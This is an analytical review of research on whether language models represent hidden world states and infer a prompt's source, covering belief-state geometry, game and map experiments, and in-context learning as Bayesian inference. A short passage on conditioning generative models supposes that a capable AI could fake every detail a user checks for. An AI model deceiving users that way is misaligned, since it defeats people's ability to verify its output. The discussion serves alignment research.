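A report of a river running uphill can exist in a world where physics rules out such rivers. On the recorded-world view, the model should favor an ordinary explanation of the report, and the web contains many. A general inductor should usually do the same.

On the text view, we might expect a model's probabilities to depend more on whether the words belong together than on whether the event could happen. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the probabilities that base models gave to paired sentences, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. The models did well when the possible event was also typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure. In the hardest pairs, the possible sentence ended with an unrelated word and the impossible one with a related word. For example, a car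 "was given a parking ticket" by an explorer in the possible sentence and by a brake in the impossible one. Every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in at least half of these pairs.

In ten models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, accuracy on the hardest English pairs never rose above chance during training, and the larger models got slightly worse, if anything. The study covered only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless object does something only a living thing can do, and used 154 English pairs for each comparison.

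These results fit the text view, but the probability of a sentence may not reflect everything the model represents about the event. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead recorded models' internal activity at the final full stop of paired sentences. The sentences in each pair were similar but described events of different kinds, such as probable and impossible ones. The researchers averaged the differences in activity within the pairs to get a direction, which they used to classify new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes far better.

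The researchers also used the directions to predict people's judgements. Only 5% of people said that someone could "clean a cloud". The prediction based on the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, was 9%, while the one based on its sentence probabilities was 57%. For "stay awake for 5 years", the figure from people was again 5%, and the two predictions were 25% and 60%, respectively. The method based on internal activity used three numbers per sentence rather than one, but the directions also did better than other sets of three numbers from the same models.

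A model can therefore represent an event as impossible and still give the sentence describing it a fairly high probability. This counts against the strict text view. A defender could reply that the directions track how people write about strange events. Neither study tested how a model continues a whole news report.

Some sentences don't describe an event. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people give near-zero likelihood to both impossible and inconceivable events, yet can tell them apart. One can imagine a world in which someone bakes a cake inside a freezer, but not one in which someone bakes it "inside a sigh". If a prompt selected worlds in which its words were true, a sentence about baking a cake inside a sigh would leave the model with nothing to predict. But a poet could have written that sentence, or a psychologist who needed a nonsensical example, so the model can still predict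 the rest of the page.

### A passage the model wrote itself

A model generating a long text continues its own output at every step, so this prompt is very common in practice. On the text view, the model should treat the passage like any other and continue its peculiarities. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes GPT-3 getting stuck repeating a sentence and then labelling the result as the output of a transformer language model. The post attributes this apparent self-recognition to GPT-3's training data, which included discussions of its predecessor GPT-2 in which people quoted similar loops and explained what they were.

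On the author and recorded-world views, the model could correctly infer that an AI wrote the passage without inferring that it is that AI. A general inductor may also treat its own output as the source it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues point out that almost any continuation would then be a correct prediction, because the model would be predicting whatever it writes. They expect this to be a problem only if the model is better at recognising its own text than at making that text realistic.

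### What more detail can do

Adding detail to a prompt rules out some of the sources that could have produced it. The table shows how many of 1,000 imaginary pages headed as a complete solution would remain if the prompt also named a research group, and how many would remain if it included experts' endorsements as well.

| Kind of page | Heading alone | Research group added | Endorsements added too |
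|---|---|---|---|
| Essay saying that there is no solution | 900 | 9 | 0 |
| Sincere but mistaken solution | 95 | 19 | 4 |
| Joke or hoax presented as a solution | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Naming the group raises the share of pages that claim a solution from 10% to 70%, but the share with a correct solution reaches only 3%. With endorsements, every remaining page claims a solution, and 17% have a correct one. More detail could raise that share, but the prompt remains an observation conditional, so pages by mistaken or lying writers can still fit it.

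*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes a prompt as specifying a property of the world, and the model as then sampling likely worlds with that property. Strictly, the prompt specifies only that someone wrote the text. The post raises the question of whether the distribution of text differs fundamentally from the distribution of possible worlds, but says the difference probably won't matter much in practice.

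A user has to check the solution itself to find out whether it is correct. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking only for proofs that a computer can verify, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. They are pessimistic because almost nothing people want from a powerful AI comes in a form we know how to verify.

Too much detail can also make the prompt so improbable that strange sources become likely. A sufficiently capable AI could fake every detail a user thought to ask for, so adding details would rule out ordinary sources much faster than it would rule out such an AI. The model might also treat such a specific text as a prompt and continue it with more instructions from the user.

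### Where the views part

The five cases turn on the following points:

- Whether the model represents hidden states, such as the weather or a writer's beliefs, separately from the wording.
- How it infers the source of a prompt. It could match the wording to similar documents, identify a likely writer, work out how the page came to exist in the physical world, or consider simulated sources as well.
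- Whether it models the recording filter separately from the events, or only learns what each kind of record usually contains.
- What it does off-distribution. A future date or an impossible event might lead it to reuse familiar wording, imagine a present-day author, forecast real events or suspect that its input is artificial.
- Whether it includes itself. A model could continue its own output as ordinary text, attribute it to some AI, or recognise that the text it is predicting is its own.

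## Evidence on whether predictors represent the state behind the text

It is hard to test on web text whether a model represents hidden states separately from wording, because nobody has a complete record of those states. Researchers therefore often use artificial sequences whose hidden state they know at every token. They look for that state in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes to make a prediction.

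### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains what prediction requires with the example of a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats. Someone who begins reading partway through can see the digits but not the machine's place in its cycle, which is the hidden state.

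A newcomer who knows how the machine works should give each of the three places a probability of 1/3. Suppose a 1 appears. The machine printed its fixed 1 with probability 1/3, or tossed a 1 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. These add up to 1/2, so the probability that it was the fixed 1, and that the toss comes next, is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. In general, if b(s) is the probability of hidden state s and the next token is x, the updated probabilities are

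b′(s′) = Σ b(s) P(x, s′ | s) / P(x)

The sum runs over s, and P(x, s′ | s) is the probability that the process emits x and moves to s′ when it starts in s. Researchers call the resulting list of probabilities a belief state, without implying that the predictor believes anything.

| Digits so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Toss comes next | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
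| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Whether the sequence so far is 10 or 101, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that must be 0 if the sequence was 101, whereas it is 1 with probability 3/4 if the sequence was 10. A predictor that kept only its next-digit probabilities would lose this difference and predict the second digit less accurately.

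A network that reads one token at a time and keeps only a running summary would need that summary to contain the belief state or something equivalent. A Transformer, however, can look back at the whole string at every step. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less obvious what the theory implies about a Transformer's contents, so they examined those contents directly.

### Belief states inside Transformers

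Shai and colleagues trained small Transformers, with four layers and 64 activations per token in each layer, on strings from two hidden processes. They calculated the ideal belief state for every possible input and used linear regression to look for it in the activations.

One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. A linear projection of the activations, fitted by regression, reproduced the fractal. The regression still worked when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs, it placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

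The other process prints two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the Transformer's internal representations with the distances between ideal belief states and with the distances between next-token predictions. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no relation, was 0.95 for belief states and 0.31 for next-token predictions. The Transformer had therefore kept distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

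Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built Transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the belief states in this linear form, so the result was not inevitable. They did not test whether their trained models used the belief states to make predictions.

Natural language has far more hidden states than a model has activations, so a large model would have to compress its belief states. One way is to keep separate beliefs about separate things. Ten independent hidden variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but separate beliefs about each variable take only 20 numbers to describe. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that models store such beliefs in perpendicular directions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two agents who respond to each other, and proves that if the ideal beliefs about them start out separate,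 they stay separate as new tokens arrive. The geometry does not seem to be unique to transformers, since *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that it also appears in recurrent networks, which, unlike transformers, keep a running summary.

### Larger models and more natural text

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes. They had designed most of these processes themselves, so the processes were probably not in the models' training data. The models had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

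The researchers then changed the activations to match a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief state implied, but inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. This suggests that the models use the representation. However, a belief state determines the next-token probabilities, so the intervention may have worked by changing only the part of the representation that encodes those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues leave this open. They also chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

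Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used documents that look much more like ordinary English than strings of letters do. A base model wrote them while a program added one of eight fixed patterns to the model's activations, which slightly changed its choice of words. The eight patterns formed a ring. At each token, the program kept the current pattern with probability 95% and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

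A linear probe, the kind of regression described above, recovered the ideal belief about the current pattern from the new model with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess at the pattern was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the documents were made. The R² was 0.41 for a control model trained on documents in which the pattern jumped at random to any of the other seven. Most of the new model's score therefore seems to come from recognising how each pattern affects wording, which a defender of the text view could accept. The gap of 0.08 between the models is better evidence that the new model had learned how the hidden state changes. This gap disappeared when Jerpelea restricted the test to the part of each document before the first change of pattern.

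The researcher had planted the hidden variable in that experiment. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief states that large pretrained models had formed by themselves, using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many simpler features. Only one group of features passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. This is weak support for belief states in natural language, though such a search could easily miss some.

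### States that leave no trace

A predictor has no reason to distinguish two hidden states, s and s′, if every possible continuation is equally likely after both:

P(future text | s) = P(future text | s′)

Suppose the machine tosses a copper coin on some days and a silver one on others. If both coins are fair, the digits don't depend on the metal, and an ideal predictor can treat the two cases as one. If the silver coin instead lands on 1 with probability 0.6, and the machine uses each coin half the time, the digits do depend on the metal. An ideal predictor would then keep track of the coin, but a real model might never learn to, because knowing which coin is in use would lower the average loss by only about 0.007 bits per toss.

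The same applies to the newspaper that prints "wet" for both rain and sleet. Andreas (2024) made a similar point in the talk *Language Models as World Models*, when a listener asked how one could tell a representation of an unlocked door from one of someone walking through it. Andreas answered that a model has no reason to represent two events separately if they always occur together.

Conversely, a predictor must track anything that changes the text, including the newspaper's reporting habits. Under the theory, we should therefore expect it to model whatever generates the text, which includes the newspaper but only those parts of the world that affect the text.

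The theory doesn't imply that the model separates the weather from those habits. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same strings, and they expect a model to learn the smallest one. The states of that process need not correspond to real things. One can define them without mentioning a world, as groups of past texts that share the same probabilities for what comes next. Every result so far could therefore fit a sophisticated version of the text view.

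### Game boards and maps of the world

Board games are a clearer case because we can recognise the hidden state. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a Transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The model learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the board position from its activations with probes. They also altered the internal representation to test whether the model used it. Shai and colleagues say that their theory explains the result, since the position determines which moves can follow.

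Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence than it seems that a model represents the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

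Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests: a model should allow the same continuations after sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and different continuations after sequences that lead to different positions. Li and colleagues had trained one Othello model on championship games and another on artificially generated games, and the two did about equally well on the older tests. On the stricter tests, the model trained on artificial games did well and the championship model did poorly. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the models' moves with other legal moves, the championship model failed at once, while the other played almost perfectly. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

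Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a suitable linear projection of a large language model's internal representations places cities and landmarks roughly where they are on the globe, and that similar projections recover dates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a simple explanation. Words for places that are close together tend to occur together in text, as do words for nearby times. The paper proves that these co-occurrence frequencies are enough to produce map-like patterns in word embeddings, which store one list of numbers for each word, and finds similar patterns in larger models.

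A probe that recovers coordinates therefore doesn't show that a model does more than track which words occur together. But the frequencies of those co-occurrences resemble a map because what people write reflects where places actually are. A model can learn this real information about the world from quite shallow features of text.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained Transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave the starting point, the destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on nearly shortest routes and a third on random walks.

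All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and the first found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But when two routes had reached the same intersection with the same destination, the models often allowed different continuations. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, they needed streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. The researchers also forced detours by replacing a model's choice, 75% of the time, with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability. The random-walk model then completed a valid route in 51% of cases, and the shortest-route model in none. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were far from recovering the true map.

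In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. They found a distinct pattern for almost every intersection, and could usually work out from the activations which intersection a given turn would lead to. To test whether the model used these patterns, they replaced the one for the taxi's current intersection with the one for another intersection near the destination. The model then chose the turn that was correct from the substituted intersection 93% of the time. It chose that turn 8% of the time when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection instead, and never when they left the activations unchanged.

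| | Shortest routes | Nearly shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted turn is legal (Vafa and colleagues) | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Score for treating equivalent routes alike, out of 1 (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection identified correctly (Beckmann and colleagues) | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

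Beckmann and colleagues trace the random-walk model's errors to the way it stores the map, with overlapping patterns for different intersections. When a journey is already long but still far from its destination, which is very rare in the training data, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and a wrong one can take over. The model then chooses a turn that would be legal at another intersection. Strengthening the correct pattern after every turn raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69, which still leaves a considerable gap.

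The reply shows that a model can have a good map and still generate routes that suggest a bad one. But the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes had poor internal maps even by Beckmann and colleagues' own measures. As in Othello, the choice of training data seems to matter most. Web text is probably more like championship games and efficient taxi routes than like random walks, because people seldom write about things that are possible but that nobody would do.

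The training history of a smaller random-walk model also fits the idea that predictors merge states until there is a reason to separate them. The model seems to have first grouped intersections by their legal turns and later distinguished individual intersections. Even then, intersections with the same legal turns kept similar patterns, so confusing two of them often did no harm.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between performance and consistency in large language models that solved puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4, which had been trained further after pretraining, solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating, but it scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is an older assistant, and nobody has examined its activations for a representation of the seating plan, as Beckmann and colleagues did for the map.

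### Planetary orbits

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits learns Newton's law of gravity. They repeatedly retrained the model on small artificial datasets and examined how it generalized from them to new cases. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions for the new cases should be consistent with it.

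The model predicted orbits very accurately. But *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that its internal representations did not encode the gravitational force, which falls with the square of distance, even after training on 20 billion tokens. The paper attributes part of this failure to the tokens. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any others, and even after training, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in the model's representation.

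Liu and colleagues instead trained models to predict the coordinates directly, and varied how many past positions the models could use. They then probed the models for the gravitational force and the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given only two past positions can't determine the whole ellipse by fitting a curve to them, so it calculates the force. A model given 100 fits an ellipse and continues it, and its long-range predictions are more accurate than the force-based model's. Liu and colleagues credit only the force-based model with finding the mechanism behind the orbits.

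That is a reasonable standard for scientific understanding, but the ellipse is not a mistake. When one planet circles one sun, the ellipse's shape and the planet's place on it determine every later position. Newton's law would make a difference if another planet passed nearby, but that never happens in Liu and colleagues' data. Representing the force would therefore not help a predictor trained on those orbits, just as representing a fair coin's metal would not help predict its flips.

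*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises another objection, that adapting a model to test it can corrupt the physics it already represented. If so, a model might fail Vafa and colleagues' test because of the retraining.

### What a probe can show

If a linear probe recovers a hidden state from activations it was not fitted to, those activations must have contained the information in an easily accessible form. Andreas explains that researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful probe might itself compute the state from the text.

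A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Andreas reports that a probe recovered the contents of beakers from a model reading laboratory instructions with about 75% accuracy, compared with 63% from assuming that the contents never changed. Results also depend on the method of measurement. Vafa and colleagues' probe identified the taxi's position in 91% of examples for the model trained on shortest routes, but only 12.7% of intersections met Beckmann and colleagues' stricter standard.

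A high score can also come from something that only correlates with the state. The orbit models that fitted ellipses still gave an R² of about 0.9 for the force, which one could mistake for evidence that they had learned Newton's law. In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state exactly, so no linear probe can show which of the two a model represents. Interventions such as moving the taxi help to show that a model uses a representation, but they don't settle what the representation encodes if they change several related quantities at once.

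A linear probe can score low even when the model represents the information, because the information may be spread over several layers or stored in a form the probe can't read. Liu and colleagues add that researchers have to decide in advance what to probe for, so they may miss a representation nobody thought of.

The game, taxi and orbit experiments also don't show whether a model separates events from the way people report them, because their training sequences were accurate records. A closer test would train a model on two records of the same weather: a complete rain gauge log and a newspaper that is more likely to report rainy days than dry ones. If changing one internal representation of rain altered the predictions for both records, in the proportions expected from the newspaper's reporting habits, that would be good evidence that the model represents the weather itself.

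## How a model infers the source, author and genre of a prompt

Most prompts leave out a good deal about where they come from. The unstated author, genre, outlet and date make up the latent source, and an ideal predictor has to allow for every source that could have produced the words so far. It gives a continuation the probability

p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(source | prompt) × p(continuation | prompt, source)

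where the sum runs over sources. Bayes' rule supplies the weights: p(source | prompt) is proportional to p(source) × p(prompt | source). The newspaper example used the same kind of average, but there the hidden state was the weather, and here it is whoever or whatever produced the page.

### A headline with three possible sources

Suppose 70% of the pages in a training set are news, 20% are fiction and 10% are satire. The prompt is the headline "Council votes to ban rain". Headlines like this are rare in news, less rare in fiction and fairly common in satire.

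| Source | Share of pages | Probability of such a headline | Product | Probability, given the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 9% |
| Fiction | 20% | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 26% |
| Satire | 10% | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 65% |

Satire is the most likely source of this page, even though it is the rarest kind. Suppose that 60% of satirical pages with such a headline quote a cloud, as do 20% of the fictional pages and none of the news pages. The ideal predictor then gives a quotation from a cloud a probability of 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 44%.

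Further details change the probabilities. If the prompt also has a news agency's name under the headline, and this name appears on half of news pages, a tenth of satirical pages and a hundredth of fictional ones, the probability of news rises from 9% to 40%. Satire is still more likely, at 57%, because satirists imitate newspapers.

The starting weights are shares of the training set, which depend on what the developer collected and filtered. If a quality filter had removed 90% of satirical pages, the probability of satire given the headline alone would be 16% instead of 65%, and fiction would be the most likely source. Two base models could therefore infer different sources for the same headline even if both had learned their training distributions perfectly.

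A real model could keep separate estimates of genre, date and author, much as the small Transformers in the belief-state experiments kept track of hidden states. It probably doesn't contain a list of sources with a weight for each. The evidence below mostly concerns whether models behave as if they had inferred a prompt's source, author or genre.

### Learning a task from examples

In-context learning may be a case of the same inference. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Few documents look like this prompt, since a biography normally goes from a person's nationality to their occupation, not to someone else's name. But each line on its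 own looks like part of a biography, and a model that infers this can predict that a nationality comes next.

Xie and colleagues call the shared feature a concept. They assume that every training document has one concept, which governs how its hidden states follow one another, and that the model fits the training distribution exactly. Under these assumptions, they prove that as the number of examples in the prompt grows, the model's most probable answer becomes the best answer for the concept behind the examples. This holds if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples provide against it.

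For instance, suppose each example is four times as likely under the right concept as under its only rival, but the join before it is only half as likely under the right concept as under the rival. Each example, with its join, then doubles the odds in favour of the right concept. After ten examples the odds have grown by a factor of 1,024, so a concept that started at 1 to 100 has reached about 10 to 1. If the join were a fifth as likely, each example would make the wrong concept more probable. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins.

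To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents from five artificial concepts, about 10 million tokens in all, and trained Transformers and LSTMs on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It did not improve with more examples when the researchers trained a model on a single concept, which leaves no concept to infer, or on random sequences that contained every possible transition between tokens. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts not in the training data.

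The theory doesn't fully explain some other results. Reordering the same four examples changed a small Transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An ideal predictor could be somewhat sensitive to order here, since the joins between examples carry some evidence, but the theorem doesn't predict such a large effect. Training loss was also a poor guide to in-context learning. In one comparison, a 12-layer Transformer and an LSTM had almost the same loss on held-out text (1.33 and 1.35), but their accuracies on prompts with 64 examples were 81% and 96% respectively. As with the artificial languages described earlier, these prompts are so improbable under the training distribution that a model's predictions on them barely affect its loss.

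### Known writers and new ones

The mixture formula leaves open which sources to include in the sum. In the town newspaper's letters, the farmer calls rain "welcome" nine times in ten and the hotel owner does so once in ten. Suppose a new letter has used "welcome" six times and "dreadful" four times. A predictor that includes only these two writers gives the farmer odds of 81 to 1, even though the letter doesn't look much like either writer's work, and so gives "welcome" a probability of 89% at the next mention of rain. A predictor that allows for a newcomer with any habit, from never using "welcome" to always using it, gives it a probability of (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58%.

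If the two regulars wrote every training letter, the known-writers predictor has the lower training loss, but the any-writer predictor does better on letters from a new writer.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied the same choice with arithmetic instead of letters. Each task had a hidden rule that multiplied eight input numbers by eight fixed weights, summed the results and added some random noise. The Transformer saw example inputs and outputs from one rule and had to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of different rules in training.

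With up to about 64 rules, the Transformer behaved like a predictor that considers only the rules in its training data. It did as well as possible on those rules and badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, it became more like a predictor that allows for any set of weights, and it solved new tasks almost as well as that predictor. The researchers place a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Training on more examples of the same rules moved the model towards the first predictor below that threshold and towards the second above it.

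Above the threshold, the model handled new tasks well partly because it had failed to minimise its training loss. The known-rules predictor would have scored better in training. Raventós and colleagues call the model's behaviour non-Bayesian because it did not match Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior. Having too few training concepts may also explain why the model trained by Xie and colleagues on only five concepts failed on new ones. The tasks in the two experiments are too different to say where the threshold would lie for the documents Xie and colleagues used.

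Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe both kinds of behaviour with one formula. They treat a model's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, which considers only the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which considers the whole range from which those tasks came. If w is the weight on memorising, then

log [w/(1 − w)] = γN^(1−α) ΔL − penalty

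Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. The penalty reflects how much more complex the memorising predictor is, which depends on how many tasks it has to store. The constants γ, α and a third inside the penalty come from fitting the formula to a trained model's predictions. In the letter example, a model with w = 1/2 would give "welcome" a probability of about 74%.

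Early in training N is small, so the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss and the model generalises. With more training this can reverse, and the model begins to memorise. It can therefore learn to handle new tasks and later lose that ability. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, a classification task and a task about drawing balls from urns. With three constants fitted across all the checkpoints of 11 training runs, it predicted the Transformer's outputs very closely. The average R² for regression was 0.97 across the versions they tried.

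They also dispute the conclusion of Raventós and colleagues that models above the threshold only get closer to the generalising predictor. In the urn task, even models trained on a great many tasks kept moving slowly towards memorising as training continued, and wider networks memorised more. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the two strategies do not always simply compete. On a task that a model could solve from either stored information or its context, the model eventually combined both, and developing one strategy could help the other emerge. A strategy that looks stable at one point in training may still disappear later.

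Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. If the prior includes a preference for simple predictors, the behaviour that Raventós and colleagues called non-Bayesian can count as Bayesian. This could make the claim too easy to defend, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior. Their version can still be tested, because its formula has few constants and makes further predictions. One prediction, which largely held up in their experiments, is that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

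The implications for base models are less clear. All these tasks are artificial, and Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings where two predictors explain nearly all the behaviour. They also tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. Web text has an enormous number of writers, and most contribute very little, which probably favours a model that can adapt to new ones. But a few authors, such as those of scripture or famous novels, appear so often that memorising them is worthwhile.

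### A consistency test with coin tosses

If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias, the order of the results carries no information. Suppose a model is given 50 tosses and assigns heads a probability of 60% on the next one. Its probability of heads on toss 100, averaged over everything it might generate in between, should also be 60%, because the tosses it generates add no information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for it in six models, including Llama 2, Mistral and two sizes of GPT-3.

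When the models generated 25 further tosses, most stayed within the range expected from an ideal Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. With 100 further tosses, they left that range more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main check, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had undergone further training, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why GPT-3.5 did worse on the coin tosses than the larger GPT-3 model.

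Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their test counts against the claim that a model treats a list of tosses as evidence about one fixed coin. But a predictor of web text has reason to consider other possibilities. The list could end and an explanation begin, or the writer could be inventing the tosses, in which case their order carries information. Falck and colleagues themselves point out that a small chance of switching to another behaviour adds up over a long sequence. If the chance is 1% at each token, the probability that a switch has occurred is 22% by the 25th token and 63% by the 100th.

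So a model could fail the test and still be averaging over sources, if some of those sources are not coins. One can describe any predictor's output as an average over some set of sources, so the Bayesian account is testable only when the sources and their weights are specified in advance, as they are in the experiments with artificial tasks.

### What a text reveals about its writer

A language model can often infer personal details about a writer from ordinary text, even when the writer hasn't stated them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models comments from real users of the discussion site Reddit and asked them to infer attributes such as each user's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time.

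One of their examples is a commuter who complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". Drivers in Melbourne make this unusual turn to keep clear of trams, so the phrase suggests the commuter lives there, even though the comment doesn't name the city. In the formula, the phrase is far more probable if the writer lives in Melbourne than if they live almost anywhere else, and this outweighs the small share of writers who live there.

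Knowing the city would help a model predict the rest of the comment, which might mention trams or Australian football. But the leading models in this study had further training, and the researchers asked them explicitly to reason about the writer. The results therefore show that a model can extract this information from the text on request, but not that a base model makes the same inference when it simply continues the comment.

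### Old bird names

A model can also infer a source from the examples used to train it. In December 2025 Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1 (training it a little more) on 208 short examples. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model that had already been given further training as an assistant. In each example a user asked for the name of a bird species, and the answer was a name that was used in the nineteenth century but no longer is.

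The fine-tuned model then gave nineteenth-century answers to questions that had nothing to do with birds. It said the United States has 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Betley and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained the model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia. It began to answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. They repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

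Betley and colleagues explain the bird result by comparing three characters the model could adopt: a modern assistant, a speaker from the nineteenth century, and a modern assistant who switches to the nineteenth century only when naming birds. A modern assistant would hardly ever give nothing but archaic names, so

P(examples | nineteenth-century speaker) ≫ P(examples | modern assistant)

Even if each old name were only ten times as likely from the nineteenth-century speaker, 208 independent examples would favour that speaker by a factor of 10²⁰⁸. But the assistant who changes only for birds predicts the same answers equally well:

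P(examples | nineteenth-century speaker) = P(examples | nineteenth century for birds only)

The fine-tuning examples fit both a general nineteenth-century speaker and one who belongs to that century only when discussing birds, so the result depends on which character the model was already more likely to adopt. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, and none by the bird-specific kind. The general character would then be simpler for the model to adopt, and a short round of fine-tuning would add little that was new. They allow that the new behaviour could come from a collection of characters who share only a period, rather than from a single coherent person.

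This applies the reasoning of the persona selection model to a date. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation came after the result and that they can't yet predict how far a given set of examples will generalise. They mention related work on harmful medical advice, which found that narrow versions of the behaviour required larger changes to a model's parameters than broad versions that fitted the training data equally well. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for the bird examples.

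Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it may alter how the model answers every later prompt. A closer test of the mixture formula would be to put the old bird names in a base model's prompt and measure how the probability of "38" changes as the list grows.

### Labels for source and date

Developers could reduce the guesswork by telling the model where each training document comes from. Gao and colleagues tried this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). For most of pretraining, they put each document's web address before its text, then finished with text alone so that the model would also work without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 33% less data matched standard pretraining on a range of tasks.

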